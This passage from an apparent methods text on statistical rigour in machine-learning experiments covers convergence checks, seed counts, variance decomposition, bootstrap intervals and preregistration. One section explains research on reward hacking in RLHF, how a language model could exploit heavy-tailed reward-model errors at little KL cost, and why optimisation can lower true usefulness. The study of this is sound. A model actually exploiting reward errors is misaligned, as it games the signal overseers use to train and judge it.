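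The theorem doesn't settle D'Amour and colleagues' case either, because it covers ordinary test error, not error under a shift. It also requires certain functions of the data to stay close to their averages, and the proof doesn't yet extend to data spread evenly over a sphere, although Defilippis and colleagues expect it can. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves similar finite-size results for kernel methods. *The φ Curve* (2025) proves such a result for part of the size of a random-feature model's fitted weights, which is closer to what a theory of shifts would need.

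### When the answer lies in the tail

Some limits depend on events so rare that an experiment may never produce one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found an example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. A reward model learns from human judgments to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. The score $U$ is the true usefulness of an answer, $V$, plus an error $X$. To stop the language model from exploiting the errors, developers penalise it for moving away from its original distribution of answers $Q$ to a new distribution $P$. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

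$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards under $Q$ are heavy-tailed, some $P$ has an average reward as high, and a KL divergence from $Q$ as close to zero, as one likes. They construct $P$ from $Q$ by making rewards above a high threshold slightly more common.

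For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for the original model, and the new model raises it to $10/t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Answers above it: original model | New model | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

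If rewards instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5. With a heavy tail, the new model can have a much higher average reward even though nearly all its answers come from the original distribution, so if true usefulness is light-tailed, average usefulness hardly changes.

The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, the average under $Q$ of $(P/Q-1)^2$, which grows in the table as the KL divergence shrinks. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that became part of Kwa and colleagues' paper, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved in 2025 that limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits the gap between the reward and true usefulness, if the two have at least some minimum correlation.

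The shape of the tail can completely change the outcome. Suppose usefulness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the errors are independent of it, and a developer keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the result depends on the errors:

| Distribution of the errors | Average usefulness of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Grows without limit |
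| Exponential, with mean 1 | Levels off at 1 |
| Heavy-tailed, such as a power law | Returns to 0 |

The first and last rows follow from theorems by Kwa and colleagues, who also state that usefulness grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens whenever the errors are independent and light-tailed. That claim is too broad because their definition of light tails includes the exponential distribution in the middle row. With exponential errors, a model could raise its penalised reward without limit through errors alone once the weight on the penalty falls below 1.

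### What Kwa and colleagues measured

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, Starling 7B, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

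They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one for 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Exploiting errors this way would yield very little reward for so much divergence, so the search found no sign of the catastrophic case.

The samples can't show what happens further out in the tail. If one answer in a million came from a heavy-tailed source, a sample of 30,000 would miss that source 97 percent of the time. Training could still make such answers common, since raising their share to 1 percent would require a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The search was better suited to finding rare answers, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

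Other gaps would remain even with unlimited samples. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward, not its error, and a light-tailed reward could in principle hide heavy-tailed errors if usefulness offset them, though they consider this unlikely. Because the set of possible answers is finite, rewards also have a maximum, so no real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem is therefore useful only if rewards follow a heavy tail up to values large enough to matter. Finally, the theorem proves that harmful distributions exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

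The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of usefulness, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They give an example with light tails in which usefulness follows a bell curve and the reward is exact except when usefulness is between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high reward then almost always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error. As the reward increases, average usefulness tends to 1 (they give 0) instead of growing without limit.

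### From experiments to theorems and back

Experimental evidence casts doubt on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which strong optimisation of a reward model eventually lowered true usefulness. Under the theory, this should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent. Either at least one of those assumptions fails in that study, or the theory does not apply to its finite setting. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness are dependent, but they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

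No finite result can contradict a pure limit theorem. If a prediction fails at size 80, a defender can reply that 80 is too small. A bound with known constants is easier to test. Suppose that, unknown to the tester, 100 test inputs are 50 pairs of duplicates, and the model fails on half of all inputs. Over many such tests, the distribution of scores would differ from the bell curve by about 12 percentage points, while the Berry–Esseen bound for independent inputs is 4.7. The tester could conclude that the inputs are not independent.

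An experiment can sometimes also distinguish a false assumption from slow convergence. Two types of network in Lee and colleagues' experiments performed worse than the kernel. Averaging the predictions of networks of the same width eliminated the difference, so variation between seeds was a better explanation than insufficient width.

A finite set of experiments can't prove what happens in the limit, because the results could change at a larger model size. A theorem can cover sizes that nobody has tested, but only if its assumptions hold there. D'Amour and colleagues' formulas apply to arbitrarily large random-feature models with inputs on a sphere and a linear target, but not to a large network trained on photographs, because its hidden weights change during training and its inputs don't fill a sphere.

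### Checking for convergence

A convergence check starts by repeating the experiment at several sizes, preferably a constant factor apart, such as 20, 40, 80 and 160 dimensions. If the theory keeps certain ratios fixed, the experiment should too. At each size, the researcher runs enough seeds to estimate the gap between the measured average and the theoretical value, and reports the spread across seeds.

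If the gap shrinks as $a\,d^{-r}$, then

$$\log(\text{gap})=\log a-r\log d,$$

so a plot of the logarithms is a straight line with slope $-r$. When the theory gives a rate, multiplying by it is a simpler check. In the table for a 1 percent failure rate, multiplying the actual errors by $\sqrt n$ gives 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7 in units where 1 is certainty. These values are levelling off, as they should if the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

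A straight line over a narrow range can be misleading, however. If the true gap is $0.02+1/\sqrt d$, the experiment never reaches the theoretical value. But a researcher who measures the gap at 20 and 160 dimensions and draws a straight line through the logarithms will get a rate of 0.43, close to the familiar one half.

| Dimension | True gap | Gap on the fitted line | True gap × $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
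| 20 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 0.178 | 0.180 | 1.13 |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 1.18 |
| 160 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 1.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 21.0 |

Up to 160 dimensions, the line is accurate to within 0.0024. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 50 runs would have a standard error of 0.007, far too large to detect an error that small. At a million dimensions, the line predicts a gap about nine times too small, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the gap vanishes.

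The last column gives an early warning because it keeps rising, when it should level off if the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. This warning would also be easy to miss with noisy measurements. Testing a much larger size helps more than filling in the range already covered. At 1,600 dimensions, the line is wrong by 0.008, more than three times its largest error at the smaller sizes. Researchers can make the check stricter by fitting the line without the largest size and testing its prediction there. They can also fit a curve with a constant floor, $c+a\,d^{-r}$, and see whether the data rule out a positive $c$. The data often won't, because four sizes give little information for estimating three parameters.

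Convergence may also be much slower near a threshold, such as the strength of stress at which a system starts to fail. Zhao gives a scaling formula for this situation, borrowed from the study of phase transitions. If $A_s(\lambda)$ is performance at size $s$ and stress $\lambda$, and $\lambda_c$ is the threshold, then

$$A_s(\lambda)\approx F\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)s^{1/\nu}\big)+s^{-\omega}\,G\big((\lambda-\lambda_c)s^{1/\nu}\big).$$

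The exponent $\nu$ determines how quickly the transition sharpens as size increases, and the second term is a correction that fades at large sizes. If $\nu$ is 2, a system of size 100 at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold should perform about as well as one of size 400 at a distance of 0.05. Results for all large sizes should therefore fall on one curve when plotted against $(\lambda-\lambda_c)s^{1/\nu}$. If the curves still move apart as $s$ grows, the proposed threshold or exponent is wrong, or the sizes are too small for the correction to be negligible. A few noisy curves are easy to line up when both $\lambda_c$ and $\nu$ are fitted, so the fit needs to be tested at a size not used to fit them.

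## Dividing a budget among runs, stresses and sizes

A convergence check needs several sizes with several seeds at each, and a broad robustness claim also needs several stresses. Few researchers have the budget for many sizes, seeds and stresses, so they have to decide which run or test would reduce their uncertainty most.

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ models with one method and tests every model in the same $R$ stress regimes. The score of run $j$ in regime $i$ is

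$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average score over all the regimes and runs that the claim covers, $a_i$ is the amount by which regime $i$ raises or lowers scores, and $b_j$ is the amount by which run $j$ is better or worse than average. The last term covers everything else, such as a run that copes unusually well with one regime, or luck in the choice of test inputs. Call the standard deviations of the three terms $s_r$, $s_s$ and $s_e$. However many scores there are, their average contains only $R$ different regime effects and $S$ different run effects. If all the effects are independent, the variance of the average is

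$$\frac{s_r^2}{R}+\frac{s_s^2}{S}+\frac{s_e^2}{RS}.$$

The table uses invented standard deviations of 6 points for regimes, 3 for runs and 2 for the rest.

| Regimes | Runs | Scores | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 2.0 |

Going from one regime to five halves the standard error with the same number of scores. The last row may need little more compute than the third, because testing a trained model again usually takes far less compute than training another. This no longer holds if the regimes differ in training data or dimension, because each regime then needs its own training runs.

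The design with one regime also looks much more precise than it is. The standard error calculated from the spread of its 20 scores would be about 0.8 points, but all 20 runs share the same regime, so that figure doesn't account for how unusual the regime might be.

Psychologists use this kind of calculation in generalizability theory to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that a researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate language learners' replies, and points out that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model that produced them. It also distinguishes random factors, which stand for a wider population, from fixed factors, which don't. If a claim covers only the regime tested, such as "robust to Gaussian noise of strength 0.45", the regime is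 fixed, the first term drops out of the formula, and 0.8 points is the right standard error. That standard error is much too small for the broader claim "robust to noise".

### Regimes that nobody sampled

The formula treats the regimes as random draws from the population the claim covers, which narrow tests seldom are. Testers tend to pick stresses that are easy to generate, and five regimes may turn out to be five strengths of the same noise. If the effects of any two regimes have a correlation of $\rho$, the first term becomes

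$$\frac{s_r^2}{R}\big(1+(R-1)\rho\big).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for five regimes and four runs rises from 3.1 to 4.9 points, and adding more regimes of this kind can't bring it below 4.2. If the claim is about natural shifts and every regime is synthetic, the average may also be wrong by an amount that the formula doesn't include.

Testing only a few regimes also gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary between regimes. If the scores from five regimes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 17. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had this problem when it tested five language models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. About 59 percent of the random variation came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. The study then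 estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a model would keep its position if the scaffold or benchmark changed. The 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could have been useless or very good. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability was only 0.51.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Now suppose a researcher compares two methods in one regime, with $n$ runs of each and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5 percent level, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80 percent of experiments, the true difference $D$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $D=2.80\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ gives

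$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2}{D^2}\quad\text{runs of each method.}$$

Scores of ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images vary with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that spread, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 90 runs of each method, and detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 10. The second figure should be 11 or 12, because the researcher must also estimate the spread from those runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) work through such calculations for reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warn that the true error rates can differ from the intended ones when scores don't meet the usual statistical assumptions.

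$s$ is hard to know. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated it from six training runs of a speech model and calculated that detecting a certain difference between accents would take 94 seeds. With only six runs behind the estimate, the true requirement could be anywhere from about 36 to 560, and the paper describes its figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Using a standard deviation from someone else's experiment is also risky, because the requirement for another measure fell from five seeds to one between two training regimes.

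Kirouane and Petrocheilos came to see repeated runs of an unchanged recipe as the control condition, because they show how much scores vary without any improvement. Until they ran these repeats, they had in effect assumed that this variation was zero. A team with a small budget would probably benefit from using its first few runs for repeats.

Reducing the spread between seeds can serve the same purpose as adding runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a setup with 4-bit weights whose scores varied about a third as much between seeds as those of the 16-bit version. That cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 6. However, those 6 runs test the 4-bit version, and a gain there may not carry over to the 16-bit version. Verma had also claimed, from one seed, that the two versions were equally good, but later retracted this.

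### Varying more than the seed

Repeating a run with a new seed leaves many other choices fixed, such as the split between training and test data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of these choices on five tasks, using 200 seeds for each source of randomness. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the search for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training, caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

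Runs that share a lucky data split or learning rate all benefit from it, so their scores are correlated and averaging them does not remove that benefit. Under the formula for correlated regimes, the average of 100 runs whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 is only about as precise as the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar result for the common practice of changing only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, the average of many such runs was only as precise as the average of two repeats of the whole procedure.

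Repeating the whole procedure 100 times, with a new hyperparameter search each time, took 1,070 hours. Searching once and then varying everything else took 21 hours. Depending on the task, the faster method was eventually as informative as 2 to 100 full repeats. Varying everything else takes no more computing time than varying the initial weights alone, so there is little reason not to do it.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* seems to contradict this, because varying the initial weights alone gave nearly the same spread as varying the data order too. But that experiment kept the training data the same, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data was the largest source of variation. Both studies also measured ordinary performance. The initial weights could matter far more under a stress that exposes underspecification.

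Bouthillier and colleagues recommend calling method A better only if a run of A would beat a run of B at least three times in four. For scores that follow a bell curve, this means a gain of about 0.95 standard deviations. Meeting their stricter standard, missing only 5 percent of such gains, takes 29 runs of each method. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75 percent of meaningful improvements.

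### Paired comparisons

Two methods tested under the same conditions share some of their luck, and this luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2s^2(1-\rho)$, and the comparison needs

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,s^2(1-\rho)}{D^2}\quad\text{pairs.}$$

A correlation of 0.8 cuts the 90 runs of each method to 18. (Bouthillier and colleagues give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A+\sigma_B$. For independent runs it is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$, so pairing saves somewhat less than their formula suggests.)

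Using the same training data, test inputs and stress regimes for both methods usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose each method's scores vary as in the first table, but the difference between the methods varies across regimes with a standard deviation of only 2 points, because a hard regime is hard for both. With four runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points if both are tested on the same five regimes and 4.4 points if each is tested on its own five.

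Giving both methods the same seed number probably does much less. When Jordan changed one weight by a tenth of a percent, his networks ended up as different as if they had unrelated seeds, and two training methods differ by far more than that. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, trained every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds, and in the three simplest variants the seed also fixed the environment's randomness in the same way. It then averaged the 50 differences between runs with matching seeds. If matching the seeds has no effect, the average is still valid but no more precise than it would be with unmatched seeds.

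### Bootstrap intervals from a few runs

That study's intervals come from the bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. The researcher draws 50 runs at random from the 50 available, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the averages from thousands of such draws. To support a claim about a method, the researcher must resample training runs rather than one model's test inputs.

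The bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few runs. With three, one resample in 27 repeats the lowest score three times, so the "95 percent" interval stretches from the lowest score to the highest. All three scores fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so for a symmetric distribution the interval contains the true average in only 75 percent of experiments.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, in a field where 3 to 10 runs are typical. They then drew small sets of these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The usual summary, the median over games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. It was also biased with few runs. For one algorithm, the bias with 5 runs was about 36 percent as large as that algorithm's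 improvement over a rival.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest, with confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples each game's runs separately. These intervals were too narrow with 3 runs and good with about 10 or more. Because the bootstrap keeps the games fixed, the intervals reflect how results would vary in new runs on the same 26 games, but not the uncertainty about a 27th game, which is the $s_r$ term again.

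### When reliability is the claim

The interquartile mean is a poor summary for showing that a method works reliably, because it discards the worst runs. If a fifth of a method's runs on a task failed completely, its interquartile mean might hardly change.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN, a standard algorithm, performed very badly in about 5 percent of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs would include no such failure 60 percent of the time. In the paper's example of this, several standard intervals were too high to contain the true average. According to the paper, about 20 runs are enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task. That seems optimistic, since 20 runs would still include no failure 36 percent of the time.

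A reliability claim should include a low quantile, such as the score that 95 percent of runs exceed, or the worst run. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* describes how to do this without assuming a distribution, using a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The arithmetic is the same as for trials without a failure. With 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of future runs will match or beat the worst score from 59 runs. At the same confidence, that share drops to 90 percent with 29 runs and to half with 5.

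Assuming that scores follow a bell curve greatly reduces the number of runs needed for the bound. Ten runs are then enough for a bound on the lowest 5 percent, set at 2.91 standard deviations below their average. If they average 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, the bound is 71.3. But DQN's failures don't follow a bell curve, and readers would most want the bound to hold for a method with rare disasters.

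Comparing the worst runs of two methods is fair only if both had the same number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean and the worst of 50 is 2.2 below, so the method with more runs looks less reliable.

### When one seed is enough

Verma uses the same sample-size formula for training language models by reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it requires 16, 44 and 99 runs to detect gains of 5, 3 and 2 points. One caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three runs, which contradicts the formula. Three runs of each method would detect such a gain less than a quarter of the time.

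The book also defends some results from a single seed. Its example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model propose several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. In one trial, the number of accepted tokens had a standard deviation of 0.082 between prompts, and the result varied by 1.6 percentage points across temperatures. Verma put the uncertainty at ±2 points and concluded that, in general, one seed is enough if such measurements within the trial show that variation between seeds must be small.

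The principle is wrong for training seeds because all the prompts in a trial go to the same model, so the spread between them doesn't show how another model would do. On pixelated images, for example, the noise from the choice of test images was less than a tenth of the spread between networks. Verma's own chapter on sample size rejects using the spread between prompts to choose the number of seeds.

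The EAGLE-3 result may well be sound for a different reason. It measures the speed of models that already exist, so the seed presumably affected only how they sampled text. Each prompt then adds its own randomness, which the spread between prompts already includes. This explanation fits Verma's list of acceptable cases better than the stated principle does. Verma accepts one seed for acceptance length and speed, but not for a 2-point training gain or a claim that a method is stable.

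One run of each method can also be enough when the gap between them is very large and someone has already measured how much results vary between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* uses a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations, which is $1.96\sqrt2$. For pixelated images, that threshold would be 6.6 points.

### Models too expensive to train twice

Developers train their largest models once, and nobody is going to repeat such a run 59 times. Many claims don't require repeated runs. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish, as Dietterich does, between evaluating a trained system and evaluating a method. If the claim is about a released model, chance effects from its training run are part of what is being measured, so the whole testing budget can go to more regimes and more inputs.

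To claim that a new recipe makes large models more robust, researchers need some idea of how much results vary between runs. They can get one with less compute in several ways, but each leaves something out.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of a smaller model | The full spread between runs at that size | Whether the spread or the gain changes with size |
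| Repeated fine-tuning of one pre-trained model | Variation from fine-tuning | Variation from pre-training |
| Repeating the last part of a run | Variation from late training data | Anything settled earlier |
| Successive checkpoints of one run | Which benchmarks give unstable scores | Whether another run would find a different solution |

Repeating runs on smaller models is the most informative substitute for repeating them at full size. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trained each of four network designs three times, but only at its smallest model size. The new design's loss was 0.0153 lower than the next-best design's, a small but clear difference ($p=0.0017$) because the runs varied so little. Three runs can be enough when the spread is that small, although they don't show that it stays small at larger sizes. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, the true spread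 was ten times as large for the bigger one.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most settings and three seeds for the 3-billion-parameter model on which its conclusions mainly rest. The effect on each category of task had the same sign in all three seeds, but verbatim recall improved in only two. A treatment with no effect would produce three differences of the same sign a quarter of the time, so the size of a gain is better evidence here than its consistency across seeds.

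Whether rankings of training data from small models hold for large ones depends on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 25 collections of text, at sizes from 60 million to about a billion parameters. For each benchmark, it divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation in scores near the end of training. Across benchmarks, this ratio accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in how often the order of two small models matched the order of the two large models trained on the same data.

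They also tested whether checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, could stand in for new runs. They trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmark scores that varied more across the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between separate runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Checkpoints can therefore help identify unstable benchmarks without extra training. But the two spreads may differ in size despite the correlation, and the benchmarks measured knowledge, mathematics and coding. None was a stress test designed to separate equally good models.

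Testing several checkpoints of one run may not reveal underspecification at all. In the earlier example with two identical measurements, the difference between the two weights stays at its initial value throughout training. Late checkpoints of one run would therefore get nearly the same score when the second measurement became noisy, even though other seeds could score from 84 to 92 percent. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) accordingly counts checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run. It also uses fewer seeds when runs need more compute, with three to five for its controlled experiments up to 64 million parameters and one to three at 163 and 431 million.

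Repeating the last part of a run has a similar weakness. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) started from a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90 percent trained and completed the training three times on different data. The average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although scores on one task ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Because the three models shared nine tenths of their training, 0.1 should be treated as a lower limit on the variation between complete runs.

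### Planning and preregistration

More runs don't help if researchers choose afterwards which ones to report, as Pawel and colleagues showed with their useless method. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) sets out a plan called ADEMP, in which researchers fix the aims, the data-generating mechanisms, the estimands (the quantities to estimate), the methods and the performance measures. They also choose the number of repetitions based on the precision they need. Estimating how often a 95 percent interval contains the true value, with a standard error of half a percentage point, takes $0.95\times0.05/0.005^2$, or 1,900 repetitions.

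Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, turned ADEMP into a template for preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before they start. They had reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies and found that many gave no reason for the number of repetitions and no measure of uncertainty. They advise testing every combination of factors where possible. Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs, but it can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two factors, such as high dimension and sensor noise, are combined.

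There is some evidence that researchers favour their own methods. *It's time! Ten reasons to start replicating simulation studies* (Lohmann, Astivia and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 59 articles on supervised learning. All 43 articles that introduced a new method presented only cases where it beat existing ones. In the other 16, which compared existing methods, no method won under all conditions. Lohmann and colleagues call this indirect evidence. Another possible explanation is that researchers don't write articles about new methods that fail.

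Researchers can get around preregistration by running a simulation in private and registering the plan after they see the result. The preregistration template suggests taking the random seed from a future event, such as a lottery draw. That would stop a team from picking a lucky training run. It would do little to prevent the kind of manipulation Pawel and colleagues describe, because the result hardly depends on the seed after 2,000 repetitions, and a team could have tried many designs beforehand.

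A fixed plan can also hinder researchers who are still learning how a method behaves. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, argue that preregistration mainly helps readers learn which conditions the researchers considered and why, and that studies of mature methods gain more from it than early studies of new ones. Yet the inventors of a new method have the strongest motive to pick favourable conditions. They could explore freely, estimate how much results vary between runs, and then preregister one final comparison under conditions they haven't tried.

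### The invented experiment again

The hypothetical team could begin with a claim small enough to test, for example that its method loses less accuracy to noise than a standard method when classifying points from two Gaussian clouds in 10 to 10,000 dimensions. The standard method can be a classifier that places a flat boundary midway between the two class averages. The table gives this classifier's expected accuracy with 5,000 training points.

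| Stress | 10 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Gaussian noise of strength 0.45 in every coordinate | 90% | 82% |
| Noise with variance 2.025 along the line joining the clouds | 79% | 76% |
| Worst-case push of length 1 | 66% | 50% |

The scores in 10 dimensions are, to the nearest point, the best any classifier could get, so more runs there could not show an improvement. The best possible scores are the same in 10,000 dimensions, but the actual scores are between 3 and 16 points lower. The team needs to find out whether any method can close that gap with 5,000 training examples.

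A team comparing two methods could train both on the same ten training sets in each of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions, for a total of 80 models. If the difference between the methods varies across training sets with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, ten sets give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point gain. The team can then test every model under every stress at several strengths without further training. A simulation can generate as many test points as needed, so the team should use 100,000 rather than 1,000. If the methods disagree on 5 percent of test points, the larger test set reduces its contribution to the standard error of the difference from 0.7 percentage points to 0.07.

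The team chose the four dimensions rather than sampling them, so it should report the results for each one separately. An average over them would mean little to someone whose data have 10,000 coordinates. If the team also wants to call the method reliable, it could pick the setting in which a failure would matter most, train 59 models there, and report the worst result. These experiments would not cover the noise of a real sensor. The team could test that only by adding measurements from a real sensor and repeating the comparison on them.
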